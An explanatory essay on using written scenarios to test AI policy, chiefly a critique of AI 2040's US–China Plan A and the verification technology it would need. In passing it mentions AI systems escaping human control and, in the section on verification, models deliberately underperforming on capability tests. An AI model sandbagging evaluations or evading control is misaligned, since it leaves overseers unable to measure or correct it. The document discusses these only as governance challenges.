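The AI Futures Project checks incentives by asking, "Is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what everyone else is doing. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

In a hypothetical treaty between two countries to limit AI development, each country gains, say, 10 points if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, cheating is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average, so a country would cheat. Cheating loses points on average only if the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. An author who writes "both countries kept the treaty" therefore has to explain why inspectors would catch more than a quarter of cheats, or why cheating is less attractive than assumed here.

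A reader of the group's essay objected that leaders often don't behave this way, citing President Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls as decisions that seem to come from pride or whim. The reader argued that a public insult from the Chinese leader could greatly change American policy while leaving both countries' incentives almost unchanged.

The AI Futures Project had partly allowed for this in its essay, which lets actors fail to serve their own interests because they can't coordinate, don't know something, or haven't considered every option, as long as the author gives the reason. In reply to the reader, it described the question as a "sanity check" and did not claim that the real world is in equilibrium. Relying on a major actor to behave very differently from what its incentives suggest is a weakness in a plan, but the plan may still be sound if its author has a good argument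 that the actor will make that particular mistake.

Writing a scenario in which everyone follows their interests exposes plans that rely on a lucky mistake, but it can miss plans that an unlucky mistake would ruin. For example, a treaty might serve both countries and still collapse after an insult. An author should therefore write the scenario twice, once with everyone following their interests and once with a leader who lashes out at a bad moment. The author also has to say whose interests count, because a president who abandons a useful treaty to look strong may be acting against the country's interests but in line with his own. If "interests" includes anything a leader might want, assuming that leaders follow their interests rules out almost nothing.

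Advocates of a law can easily forget that its enforcers have incentives too. Neil Chilson, a former senior official at the US Federal Trade Commission, applied this idea to California's SB 1047 in Out of Control's *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, written as the bill neared its final votes in the legislature. The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to take reasonable care against "critical harms". Chilson imagined that in 2030 a faulty security update stops millions of Californian computers from starting. It causes $400 million of damage, and one person suffers kidney damage when a home dialysis machine fails. A small subcontractor had checked the update with a tool built on a famous company's AI model.

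The prosecutor in Chilson's story wants a big, winnable case, so he pursues the famous company instead of the subcontractor. The bill set a damage threshold of $500 million, but it also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million is close enough. He then uses the accident as evidence that the company's precautions were unreasonable. In a separate story, an official who wants to stop AI development opens investigations that delay new models even though no accident has happened.

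Chilson had opposed the bill from the start, and he chose enforcers who would make it look bad. His prosecutor's story also stops before a judge decides whether the two sums are comparable. His answer is that, in his experience, companies often settle to avoid expensive litigation even when they think the law is on their side. The stories identify wording that a careful drafter might want to tighten, but they don't show how often a prosecutor would try this.

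### Why a plausible success story is not enough

An author who tries several times to write a plausible story of a policy succeeding, and always gets stuck at the same step, has probably found the policy's weak point. Failing to write the story doesn't prove that the policy is bad, since the author may not know enough about how governments work or what AI systems can do.

A story in which a plan succeeds proves much less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan turns a bad ending into a good one in 10 per cent of plausible futures, turns a good ending into a bad one in 20 per cent, and makes no difference in the rest. Its advocate can still write a plausible story in which it saves the world, even though the plan lowers the chance of a good ending by 10 percentage points.

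A story doesn't show how sure its author is of each part. The AI Futures Project points out how awkward it would be to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". In a story, the country either does it or doesn't. Readers can't easily tell a confident prediction from a detail the author needed to keep the plot moving, so they may spend their time attacking the detail. The group uses footnotes and supplements to reduce this problem. Working out a vivid story may also make authors too confident in it.

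Planners also need something to compare a plan with. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kokotajlo sees Plan A as a "floor". On this view, when a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters should ask where the proposal eventually leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. It is fair to ask this of someone who offers a complete strategy for advanced AI, but it seems too harsh a test for a retraining programme, which might help some workers without settling humanity's future.

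### Having a language model write the story

Scenario scrutiny depends on the author's judgement at every step, so two careful authors may reach different conclusions. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, tried a more standardised version. They used GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, to write stories of about 300 words, each set in the United States in 2029 and showing a particular harm from AI-generated news. They then gave the model the text of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to disclose certain AI-generated content, and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force.

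The researchers started with 50 types of harm and asked GPT-4 for three pairs of stories about each. They dropped 11 types, including discrimination and physical harm, because GPT-4 could not depict them reliably. That left 117 pairs. The researchers recruited 234 people living in the US, who each read three pairs, so six people rated every pair. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on how severe the harm was, how plausible the story was, how many people the harm could affect, and how specific the harm was to vulnerable people.

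Average severity fell from 3.66 without the law to 3.28 with it, and the score for the number of people affected fell from 3.79 to 3.56. Plausibility hardly changed. Severity fell by 0.89 for copyright problems and by 0.63 for harms to workers, such as job losses among journalists. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change for education, security or social cohesion. They concluded that people saw the law as helpful in some areas and largely ineffective in others.

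One pair of scenarios shows the weakness of this approach. A reader called Mary feels trapped among highly partisan news stories. In the rewritten version, labels reading "AI-generated" prompt her to question what she reads and look for opposing articles by human writers. The average severity score fell from 4.67 to 2.67. But GPT-4 wrote the labels' effect on Mary into the scenario, and the raters only judged the result. Their scores therefore don't show whether real readers would respond as Mary does, which a policymaker would want to know.

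Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that most of the stories assume the law is enforced effectively, which leaves out whether publishers would gain by evading it. GPT-4 could also misread the law. In one rewritten story, people trust articles with an AI label because they think it means a human editor has checked them. Article 50 exempts text from its disclosure rule if an editor has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it, so a label would more naturally suggest that no editor had done so. Current models may make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4, which is now far out of date, but raters could still judge only the effects that the model had put into the story.

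### Testing university rules as AI becomes more independent

Another reader of the AI Futures Project's essay pointed out that every scenario relies on assumptions, often unstated, about who may decide, who can overrule them, and who will comply without enforcement. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) looks for such gaps in existing rules. The stakes are far lower than in a race to superintelligence, but universities have already written the policies, so the researcher doesn't have to invent them.

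Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and fixed the collection on 20 July 2026, before judging any cases. The 15 scenarios came in five groups of three. Within each group, the activity stayed similar while the AI system became more independent. In one group, a system privately helps a student during a lecture, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal. Pairing every scenario with every university gave 75 cases.

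For each case, Poudyal scored the documents from 0 to 3 on six points:

- whether they recognised the situation
- whether someone had the authority to decide
- whether the rules agreed with one another
- whether an affected person could follow a procedure
- whether safeguards covered the main risks
- whether the university had a way to update its rules

Poudyal counted a case as resolved only if the documents prescribed an answer and got full marks for recognition, authority, procedure and safeguards, with at least 2 for consistency. Poudyal did not average the scores, because excellent principles are little use if nobody has the power to apply them. A case could also pass through "structured discretion", where a named person decides using stated criteria and a procedure, and someone can review the decision. Telling a student to consult a lecturer was not enough if the documents didn't say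 how the lecturer should decide.

| What the AI system does | Resolved by a rule | Structured discretion | No complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts with little or no supervision | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 55 |

The rules worked best for assessed coursework, where universities already had procedures for judging whether a student's work was acceptable. Four of the five could resolve a case where a student delegated an assignment to AI. The rules did worst when AI represented a person. None of those 15 cases had a complete answer, even the ones where a system only helped a student privately during a lecture.

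The documents named someone responsible in all 75 cases, but in 50 of them they gave that person too little guidance about how to decide or what process to follow. The other five unresolved cases came close to passing. Poudyal concludes that universities need to connect the people in charge to criteria, procedures and appeals, and that another list of principles would not help much.

The numbers depend heavily on the judgement of Poudyal, who built the scenarios and assigned all 450 scores. No second researcher checked whether they would score the documents the same way. Thirty of the 50 cases failed only on authority, so the results also depend heavily on the strict threshold for authority. University staff may also have internal procedures, or handle strange cases sensibly without any.

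A passing case shows only that someone could reach a decision, which might still be a bad one. The scenarios also stop before anyone reacts to the rules. A student who learns that nobody can rule on AI attendance might start sending a system to every lecture, and other students might copy them. An author using scenario scrutiny would write those reactions next.

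## What did the AI 2040 scenario test, and what do its critics say?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed published test of a single AI strategy. The strategy is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo and five co-authors follow the deal year by year, drawing on tabletop exercises and conversations with AI company staff and policymakers. More than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as verification, security and economics.

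### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and in 2029 the US and China agree to stop racing. Without the deal, companies would have fully automated AI research and reached superintelligence in 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists four principles behind the deal. The two governments ban intelligence explosions. Companies publish how they design, train and align their most advanced systems, though data centres that serve customers stay private. Several companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single project gains an overwhelming advantage. Finally, each side can destroy the other's new computing power if the deal breaks down.

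In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson describes how the US and China can each destroy the other's compute in the scenario. The US puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily strike them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them encrypted "continue" messages. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

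Companies resume training more capable systems in January 2030. The two governments cap how capable AI may become and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they pause once the systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and put them to work on alignment, medicine and much else. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep control of everyday policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows. Astral Codex Ten explains that it comes so soon only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to be sure it is safe.

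AI 2040 assumes that the US acts wisely while other countries behave believably. That assumption has to hold long after a treaty is signed in 2029, because the US holds presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 and each new administration has to keep choosing well. The scenario therefore tests whether China would agree to the deal, whether it would cheat and how the deal would affect the economy, but not whether American voters would put up with the deal for eleven years.

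### What has to be true for the plan to work

The authors expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. They also expect an unrestrained race to end with people losing control of these systems, or with a tiny group controlling everyone else. A reader who rejects either prediction has little reason to accept the drawbacks of the deal.

Alignment also has to fall within a certain range of difficulty. If companies could solve it in a few months, nobody would need the deal, and if it took fifty years, the deal would probably collapse first. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, his survey of the arguments, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits this point to a reader and accepts it.

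Some details, such as the January 2030 restart date, matter less than they seem to. The two governments restart then because they quickly become confident that nobody can steal the trained models. The AI Futures Project says the scenario doesn't depend on the date, because the governments could stay paused for longer. It depends more on their eventually being able to agree on whether theft is possible, which the project calls "somewhat loadbearing".

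AI 2040 assumes that the deal will decay. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so a dangerous system that needs a city-sized data centre today may one day need only a university's computers. Inspectors could then no longer find everyone capable of building one. A country might also have hidden some chips at the start, and a secret project could eventually catch up.

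A calculation shows why the authors don't want to wait for generations. If a deal had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the plan is sensitive to it. At 10 per cent a year, the deal would fail before 2040 about two times in three.

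*AI 2040* includes branches where things go wrong, such as China cheating aggressively or regulators approving a flawed safety case. If the deal collapses, each side is supposed to destroy the other's new data centres. Each would keep a reserve of chips about as large as its stock before the deal, so the race would restart with roughly the computing power of 2029.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The authors compare their plan with four others that the US might follow:

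- **Plan B, fight China:** the US sabotages rival AI projects to buy itself time.
- **Plan C, burn the lead:** American developers use up their head start on safety work, roughly as in AI 2027.
- **Plan D, race to superintelligence:** companies continue much as they do now.
- **Plan S, shut it all down:** governments halt all progress at the frontier for at least a few years.

One of the authors ranks Plan S below Plan A but well above Plans B, C and D, and adds that the other authors may disagree. The AI Futures Project lists Plan S among the plans that might compete with its own. The list also includes limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a "domestic-first" version of Plan A, in which the US regulates its own companies before seeking a deal.

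AI 2040 is not a prediction of what Washington will do. According to Timewell's (2026) guide for executives, the scenario's authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and consider Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50 per cent.

AI 2040 favors Plan A over Plan S mainly because a total halt would probably be unstable. A halt gives companies and voters little in return for their patience, whereas Plan A keeps delivering better AI and more wealth. *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a halt can't last for millennia, and that when it ends the world will have to choose among the other plans again.

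Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, expects people working with AI systems on alignment to converge on wrong answers and then push ahead. If he is right, ten extra years may only give researchers more time to become confident in those answers. He thinks the best thing about Plan A is that it might produce evidence frightening enough to move world leaders to Plan S. His objection is about how hard alignment is, which writing a scenario can't settle.

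### Too many lucky steps?

Mowshowitz quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction was that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out". On reflection, Hobbhahn decided that the problem was simply very hard and that the scenario's plan was the best available. Mowshowitz adds that every detailed account of the future, even an accurate one, contains unlikely events.

That reply works for details the plan doesn't depend on, such as whether the American data centres end up in Mongolia or somewhere else within China's reach. It doesn't work for steps the plan needs. If there were six of these, each independent and 80 per cent likely to succeed, all six would succeed only 26 per cent of the time. A critic should therefore count only the steps that have no substitute.

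The authors' low odds refer to the chance that governments will adopt the plan, which could be tiny even if the plan would work very well. Kokotajlo defends recommending "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, argues that the plan is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, since strong transparency and verification would achieve a lot on their own. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, expects the plan to change in practice.

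Greenblatt may be right, but the main story can't show it because America chooses well throughout. Testing his claim would mean rewriting the story with half the plan missing. The AI Futures Project has asked for variants that change one or more of its assumptions, and this one seems especially worth writing.

### Politics at home

Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts, published his remaining objections in the essay *Selective Optimism*. He thinks the scenario gives too much attention to rivalry between countries and too little to conflict within them. He expects AI to cause serious political disruption in both the US and China well before superintelligence. Republicans already worry that technology companies will censor them, and Democrats worry about the power of technology billionaires. China's leaders worry about keeping control of their population.

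Ngo doubts that fear of a foreign rival would outweigh these fears. Even at the height of the Cold War, civil rights and other domestic conflicts absorbed much of America's attention, and the country never raced against the Soviet Union as hard as it could have. He also worries that treating a race as inevitable makes one more likely. He thinks that a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation, and that leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to consolidate their power.

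Mowshowitz replies that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, so most of them would dismiss a scenario that ignored it. This explains why AI 2040 begins with China, but it doesn't answer Ngo's point about what makes a treaty last. The Iran agreement supports Ngo's point, because the US abandoned it after electing a new president.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* launch post noticed that the scenario also leaves out nationalisation. If voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it, a president could take the companies over. In the scenario, candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas during the 2028 campaign, and nationalisation would be an easy one to promote. It could also greatly change the plan, which relies on many private companies catching up with one another.

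The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. It says it is especially uncertain about the scenario's treatment of American governance, partly because the subject is further outside its expertise, and it published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August. The objection still applies to the method as well as the plan, because the project didn't hold American politics to the standard of realism it required of everyone else. It could fix this by writing a second scenario in which the US signs the deal in 2029 and then elects a president in 2032 who has promised to leave it.

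Ngo also complains that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, the scenario hands power to AI in 2040. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. But the date is in the title, so many people will hear only that a group worried about AI wants to hand over power by 2040. Ngo suggested removing every date after the deal. Mowshowitz disagrees, because critics would then dismiss the scenario as too vague. A better solution might be to keep the dates and mark each major event as desired, expected or merely convenient. The authors do some of this in a supplement, but most readers won't open it.

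### Would either government sign?

China signs because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. Friedman thinks, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that the US would refuse for the same reason. China would get access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. If the US instead offered a deal that preserved its lead, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China. Even good inspections, which can show that both sides are keeping a deal, can't create a deal that both sides want.

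A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suspects that China might instead sign the agreement to slow America down while running a secret project. The slowdown would benefit China even if the secret project failed. China's signature would therefore be weak evidence of good faith, though this would be less of a problem if the slowdown were good for both countries.

Mowshowitz accepts that there may be no deal today that both governments would accept. He expects this to change if AI becomes frightening enough, because a deal would then save both sides from much greater losses. He compares it to Covid, when governments adopted lockdowns and huge cash payments that would have sounded absurd a few months earlier. The comparison is a fair reason not to rule a deal out, but those governments were acting mostly on their own territory, and a shared emergency doesn't guarantee that rivals will agree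 on how to divide the gains.

The terms are also incomplete. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan describes in detail how governments would see all use of computing power, but gives them no real procedures for making decisions. In a reply beneath it on LessWrong, one of the plan's authors says that the team debated how much structure to impose. They argue that even a loose arrangement, with countries muddling through case by case, would be a significant improvement, and invite critics to propose something better.

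The AI Futures Project found the same gap in calls for a democratic, multinational AGI project. In Plan A, the US and Chinese governments have to decide repeatedly how far to raise the limit on AI capability. If the US thinks a system is safe and China doesn't, the scenario has to show what happens next. This looks like a fault in the plan that the AI Futures Project should have caught using its own method.

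### Spare chips and public algorithms

Davidson's more technical criticism is probably the most damaging to the plan as written. Plan A holds back AI software while companies keep building data centres. He compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. If the deal fails, all the chips in those data centres become available for an intelligence explosion.

Total computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and about another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The 100-fold increase by 2033 would then make it 25 times faster (5 × 5), and the 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would make it 625 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and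 14 hours in 2040.

The AI Futures Project's best guess is six times instead of five, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between 3.5 and 8. Across that range, the 2040 explosion would take from about two hours to two and a half days. The exact number deserves little weight because it comes from extrapolating one estimate across a 10,000-fold increase, but even two and a half days would leave governments very little time to react.

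AI 2040 addresses this problem with a threat to destroy the data centres of any country that cheats. Forethought's essay questions whether anyone would carry it out. Under nuclear deterrence, each country refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. Under this threat, China would have to attack American data centres if the US cheated, knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the US could quickly rebuild. By the 2030s, this could mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides.

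Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 30 points by carrying out the threat, 100 in a catastrophic race, and nothing in a race that goes well. It should carry out the threat only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 30 per cent. A leader who puts it at 10 per cent would rather race, and a rival who knows this has less reason to keep the deal. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in the scenario's 2040 it has a little over half as much computing power as the US but only a tenth as much in the protected reserves. Destroying everything else would leave it far behind.

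Davidson prefers to start by limiting chips and chip factories, and to let capability rise slowly through better software. The main drawback is safety, because companies with less computing power may have to replace large models that reason in readable language with more efficient designs whose reasoning people can't read. Better software is also more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but he points out that governments can easily add chips later, whereas nobody will want to destroy data centres worth trillions of dollars. This flexibility is a good argument for limiting chips first, because so much about verification and alignment is still unknown.

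Open research adds to the danger. Companies in Plan A may study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the countries in the deal then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Publication helps outsiders find safety problems and makes cheating easier to detect, but it also means that a country that leaves the deal could immediately use every forbidden technique. Public research might also produce a method that needs far fewer chips, which would undermine controls that rely on finding large data centres. A defender can reply that such a sudden breakthrough is unlikely because most progress has depended on large amounts of computing power, but a single breakthrough would be enough to undermine the controls.

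This also conflicts with the principle that progress should be reversible, because governments can destroy data centres but can't erase knowledge of an algorithm. If the deal collapsed in 2036, the two countries might return to their 2029 stocks of chips but would still have the algorithms of 2036. China would also have caught up on algorithms, and Davidson worries that it could then win the new race and produce a single global dictator.

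How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly kill everyone, making a later one faster adds little harm. But if the risk of extinction is only 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version limiting chips instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce, and says it would like to see that scenario written.

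These objections count against the plan, but they are a success for the method. Davidson could calculate how dangerous a breakdown would be because AI 2040 included its figures for computing power. He couldn't have done the same with a general call for international cooperation.

### An economy 200 times larger

In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with limits on AI and robots. That is between seven and eight doublings in ten years. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the interview with Kokotajlo, describe the economy as roughly doubling every year. At a more familiar growth rate of 3 per cent a year, that increase would take about 180 years.

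In the scenario, AI systems take over most office work, and the US government compensates people with a "citizen's dividend". Astral Codex Ten reports that the dividend rises from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. For about 340 million Americans, the 2035 payment would total roughly $540 trillion, several times the world's current annual output.

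Ngo thinks AI 2040 moves too quickly from what AI can do in tests to what it does in the world. AI systems have passed one difficult test after another without transforming society to match. One reader of Mowshowitz's survey, who works on putting AI into businesses, blames legal liability, purchasing rules, unwritten knowledge and the inertia of large organisations. More intelligent AI may not remove these obstacles. New companies built around AI could replace the old ones instead, but such replacements have usually taken decades.

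Mowshowitz thinks the economic forecasts are too optimistic but that slower growth would barely change the recommendation. He is right about the technical case for the deal, since an AI system could escape human control while most offices still worked as they do now. But slower growth would weaken the political case, because rising wealth is part of what keeps voters and companies loyal to Plan A, and part of the reason for choosing it over a halt. If the dividend stayed at $25,000 while people lost their jobs to AI, they might turn against the deal much sooner.

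### If AI progress turns out to be slow

Many critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Ramez Naam thinks diminishing returns make a rapid intelligence explosion improbable. He also calls the plan's controls "profoundly authoritarian", though he accepts that its authors intend the opposite. If he is right about the technology, governments would be accepting intrusive inspections and limits on computing to prevent something that was unlikely to happen anyway.

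Mowshowitz agrees that nobody who expects slow progress should support Plan A. He objects when critics compare it with a future where AI advances quickly, nobody restricts it and nothing goes badly wrong. He thinks anyone who accepts that superintelligence is close has to say how they would handle it, and that few of the plan's opponents have done so.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know which side is right. He notes that superintelligence arrives by 2040 in every version of the scenario unless people make an enormous effort to stop it. He would oppose the plan if he were confident that AI was an ordinary technology, and would lean towards it if he expected superintelligence in 2030. For now, he favours work that helps in either case, such as better computer security and protection against pandemics.

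Buterin also suggests that the two camps agree in advance on events that would show AI had become dangerous, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or a very severe pandemic. If enough of them happened within a set period, both camps would become more open to a slowdown. Both could accept this because sceptics expect few of the events to occur and worried people expect many. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have often ignored warning signs they once treated as obvious red lines. An intelligence explosion inside a company could also begin before unemployment rose, so a useful list would need to include evidence from AI research.

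This objection shows a limit of testing a plan in only one future. AI 2040 explains in detail what its deal would do in a world heading for superintelligence in 2030, but says little about a world where AI merely keeps improving. A government in 2029 might not know which world it was in. Before signing, it would want to know what it would give up by accepting the inspections and limits if the threat never came, and how it could lift them.

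## What if a plan needs verification technology that does not exist yet?

The AI Futures Project found a timing inconsistency in its draft of AI 2040. The United States and China were to pause AI development before either had a system that could program better than people, but much of the technology for verifying the pause did not exist. The project then added an earlier effort to the story, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines.

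Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Two presidents can agree to a pause within a week if they are frightened enough, but engineers need years to build the equipment to check it. Adding the programme made the story more consistent and changed what the group wants governments to do now.

An author can easily abuse this kind of repair. The author can assume that a government funds the programme, but has to defend the prediction that the engineers finish in time. The comparison with the original Warp Speed is slightly optimistic, because Warp Speed backed several vaccines at once and needed only one or two to work, while a verification programme may need nearly all of its parts to work.

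### The timing test

A new tool can help a plan only if it arrives before the plan needs it:

start date + development time + installation time ≤ date of need

A technology's lead time is the time needed to develop and install it. Suppose two governments need to monitor each other's data centres from mid-2029, and engineers need two years to develop the equipment and one year to install it. The engineers then have to start by mid-2026.

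If AI progress is faster than expected and the governments need the equipment in mid-2027, the programme would have to start by mid-2024. A programme that began in mid-2026 would deliver two years late even if everything went to plan. Extra money might shorten the delay, for example by letting factories start production before the design is final, but a flaw in the design would then mean replacing everything they had made.

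A plan may also need different tools at different times, so its author should give each tool its own deadline. In AI 2040, for example, the deal begins with a pause in 2029, and companies resume training in January 2030. During the pause, inspectors mainly have to confirm that large data centres are not training anything. Once training resumes, they have to know what each data centre is training, which is much harder.

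The test is harder to pass when a plan needs several tools at once. If three tools each have an 80 per cent chance of being ready, and their delays are independent, the chance that all three will be ready is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Real delays often share a cause, such as a late budget or a shortage of specialist engineers. All three components would be ready 80 per cent of the time if they always succeeded or failed together, but only 40 per cent of the time if their failures never coincided.

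When a plan needs only one of three tools, though, shared causes of delay make it less likely to succeed. If each tool has an 80 per cent chance of being ready and their delays are independent, at least one will be ready 99 per cent of the time. If they all depend on the same budget or factory, that figure falls towards 80 per cent. A planner can make the delays more independent by giving the tools to different teams with different suppliers.

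### What governments would have to check

A government that signs a deal like the one in AI 2040 needs to know where the other side's AI chips are, what the other side is using them for in its data centres, and whether it is running a hidden project elsewhere.

Governments can already do a fair amount to verify where AI chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares physical inspections, which could begin immediately if inspectors had access, with features on the chips that would report their location remotely. Satellite images help verify activity at large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one data centre in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not always match the activity at the sites.

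*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that satellites reveal little about the computation inside a building. It distinguishes unilateral methods, such as spying and satellite imagery, from cooperative ones, in which a country actively helps others check that it is complying. Rules about computation need cooperative methods. The new difficulty is that a country has to prove what its computers are doing without giving away military secrets, customers' data or the AI models themselves.

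*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

Network taps sit on every cable that carries information between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of everything that passes, and the inspecting country receives only the hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the original data. The inspectors then pick some records at random and ask the owner to produce them. If the owner has altered a record, its hash won't match the one the inspectors received.

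The inspectors still can't look at the records directly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the same approach, in which the owner feeds the records into a secure evaluation environment that reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose. Computers there can repeat a sample of the recorded work to confirm, for instance, that an approved model produced a given answer. The two countries don't need a processor that both trust, which is a big advantage when each suspects the other's chips.

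Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors have to check. Suppose a data centre's owner has falsified 300 records and inspectors check a random 1 per cent of the records. The chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But the taps record only what passes through them, so inspectors still have to search the building for cables that bypass the taps.

### Engineering problems and research problems

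Most of this system needs engineering rather than new science, but the engineering is hard. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) lists several open questions about tapping the very fast optical links between the chips. A tap diverts part of the light in a fibre, and engineers don't yet know whether the remaining signal will need amplifying. They also don't know whether factories can make enough of the hardware in time. The first question affects development time and the second affects installation time, so both parts of the lead time are uncertain.

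Zero-knowledge proofs would let a data centre's owner prove mathematically that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data, but they are closer to a research problem. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore treats them as a backup, to use if they mature, and relies mainly on evaluating records on computers that are not connected to any network.

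Telling whether an AI system is dangerous is a harder research problem. Taps and hashes could prove that a data centre ran a particular model, but a treaty also has to define which models are acceptable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* avoids this problem by using the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for danger. AI 2040 can't avoid it so easily, because its governments agree to cap capability and raise the cap over time. They would have to measure capability in systems that might deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging), which Harack and colleagues list among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models.

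### How long would the tools take?

Harack and colleagues compare what governments could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. For rules on what data centres compute, the answer goes from "no" to "yes". This may take less than five years, since they write elsewhere that it appears possible "within a few years". For detecting and responding to AI emergencies, the answer goes from "no" to "maybe", and for rules on AI weapons, only from "very limited" to "limited".

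One such scheme would mainly require companies to install purpose-built verification hardware in their data centres, and the countries to build a data centre that each side has checked, where they could run tests on confidential material.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make the technical problem difficult. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms rapidly increase what each chip can do, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. These assumptions make their "yes" more convincing, but it depends on five years of serious effort, which governments might not make until a crisis arrives.

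AI 2040 has a shorter estimate. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's verification supplement describes monitoring technology that would take one to two years to get ready. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* collects simpler measures for enforcing American limits on chip exports, which governments could introduce in about a year.

Applying the timing test to a deal in mid-2029 gives very different deadlines:

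| Method | Estimated lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting known data centres | Could begin immediately, given access | Mid-2029 |
| Checking chip exports (Avellar) | About 1 year | Mid-2028 |
| Monitoring data centres (Astral Codex Ten) | 1–2 years | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Verifying rules on data-centre computation (Harack and colleagues) | Up to 5 years of serious effort | Mid-2024 |

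The estimates in the last two rows are more compatible than they seem, because working devices could be ready well before two rival governments have installed them everywhere and agreed to rely on them. For a treaty, the date of full installation and agreement matters more. A cautious author would therefore treat one to two years as an estimate for the equipment alone, and write at least one version of the scenario in which the complete system takes four or five years.

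### Can inspectors find the chips?

Under Plan A, the two governments would first locate every AI chip they can. Most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the others through the sales records of chip designers and manufacturers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Each government would then move the chips it found to licensed data centres open to the other's auditors, and send all new chips there too.

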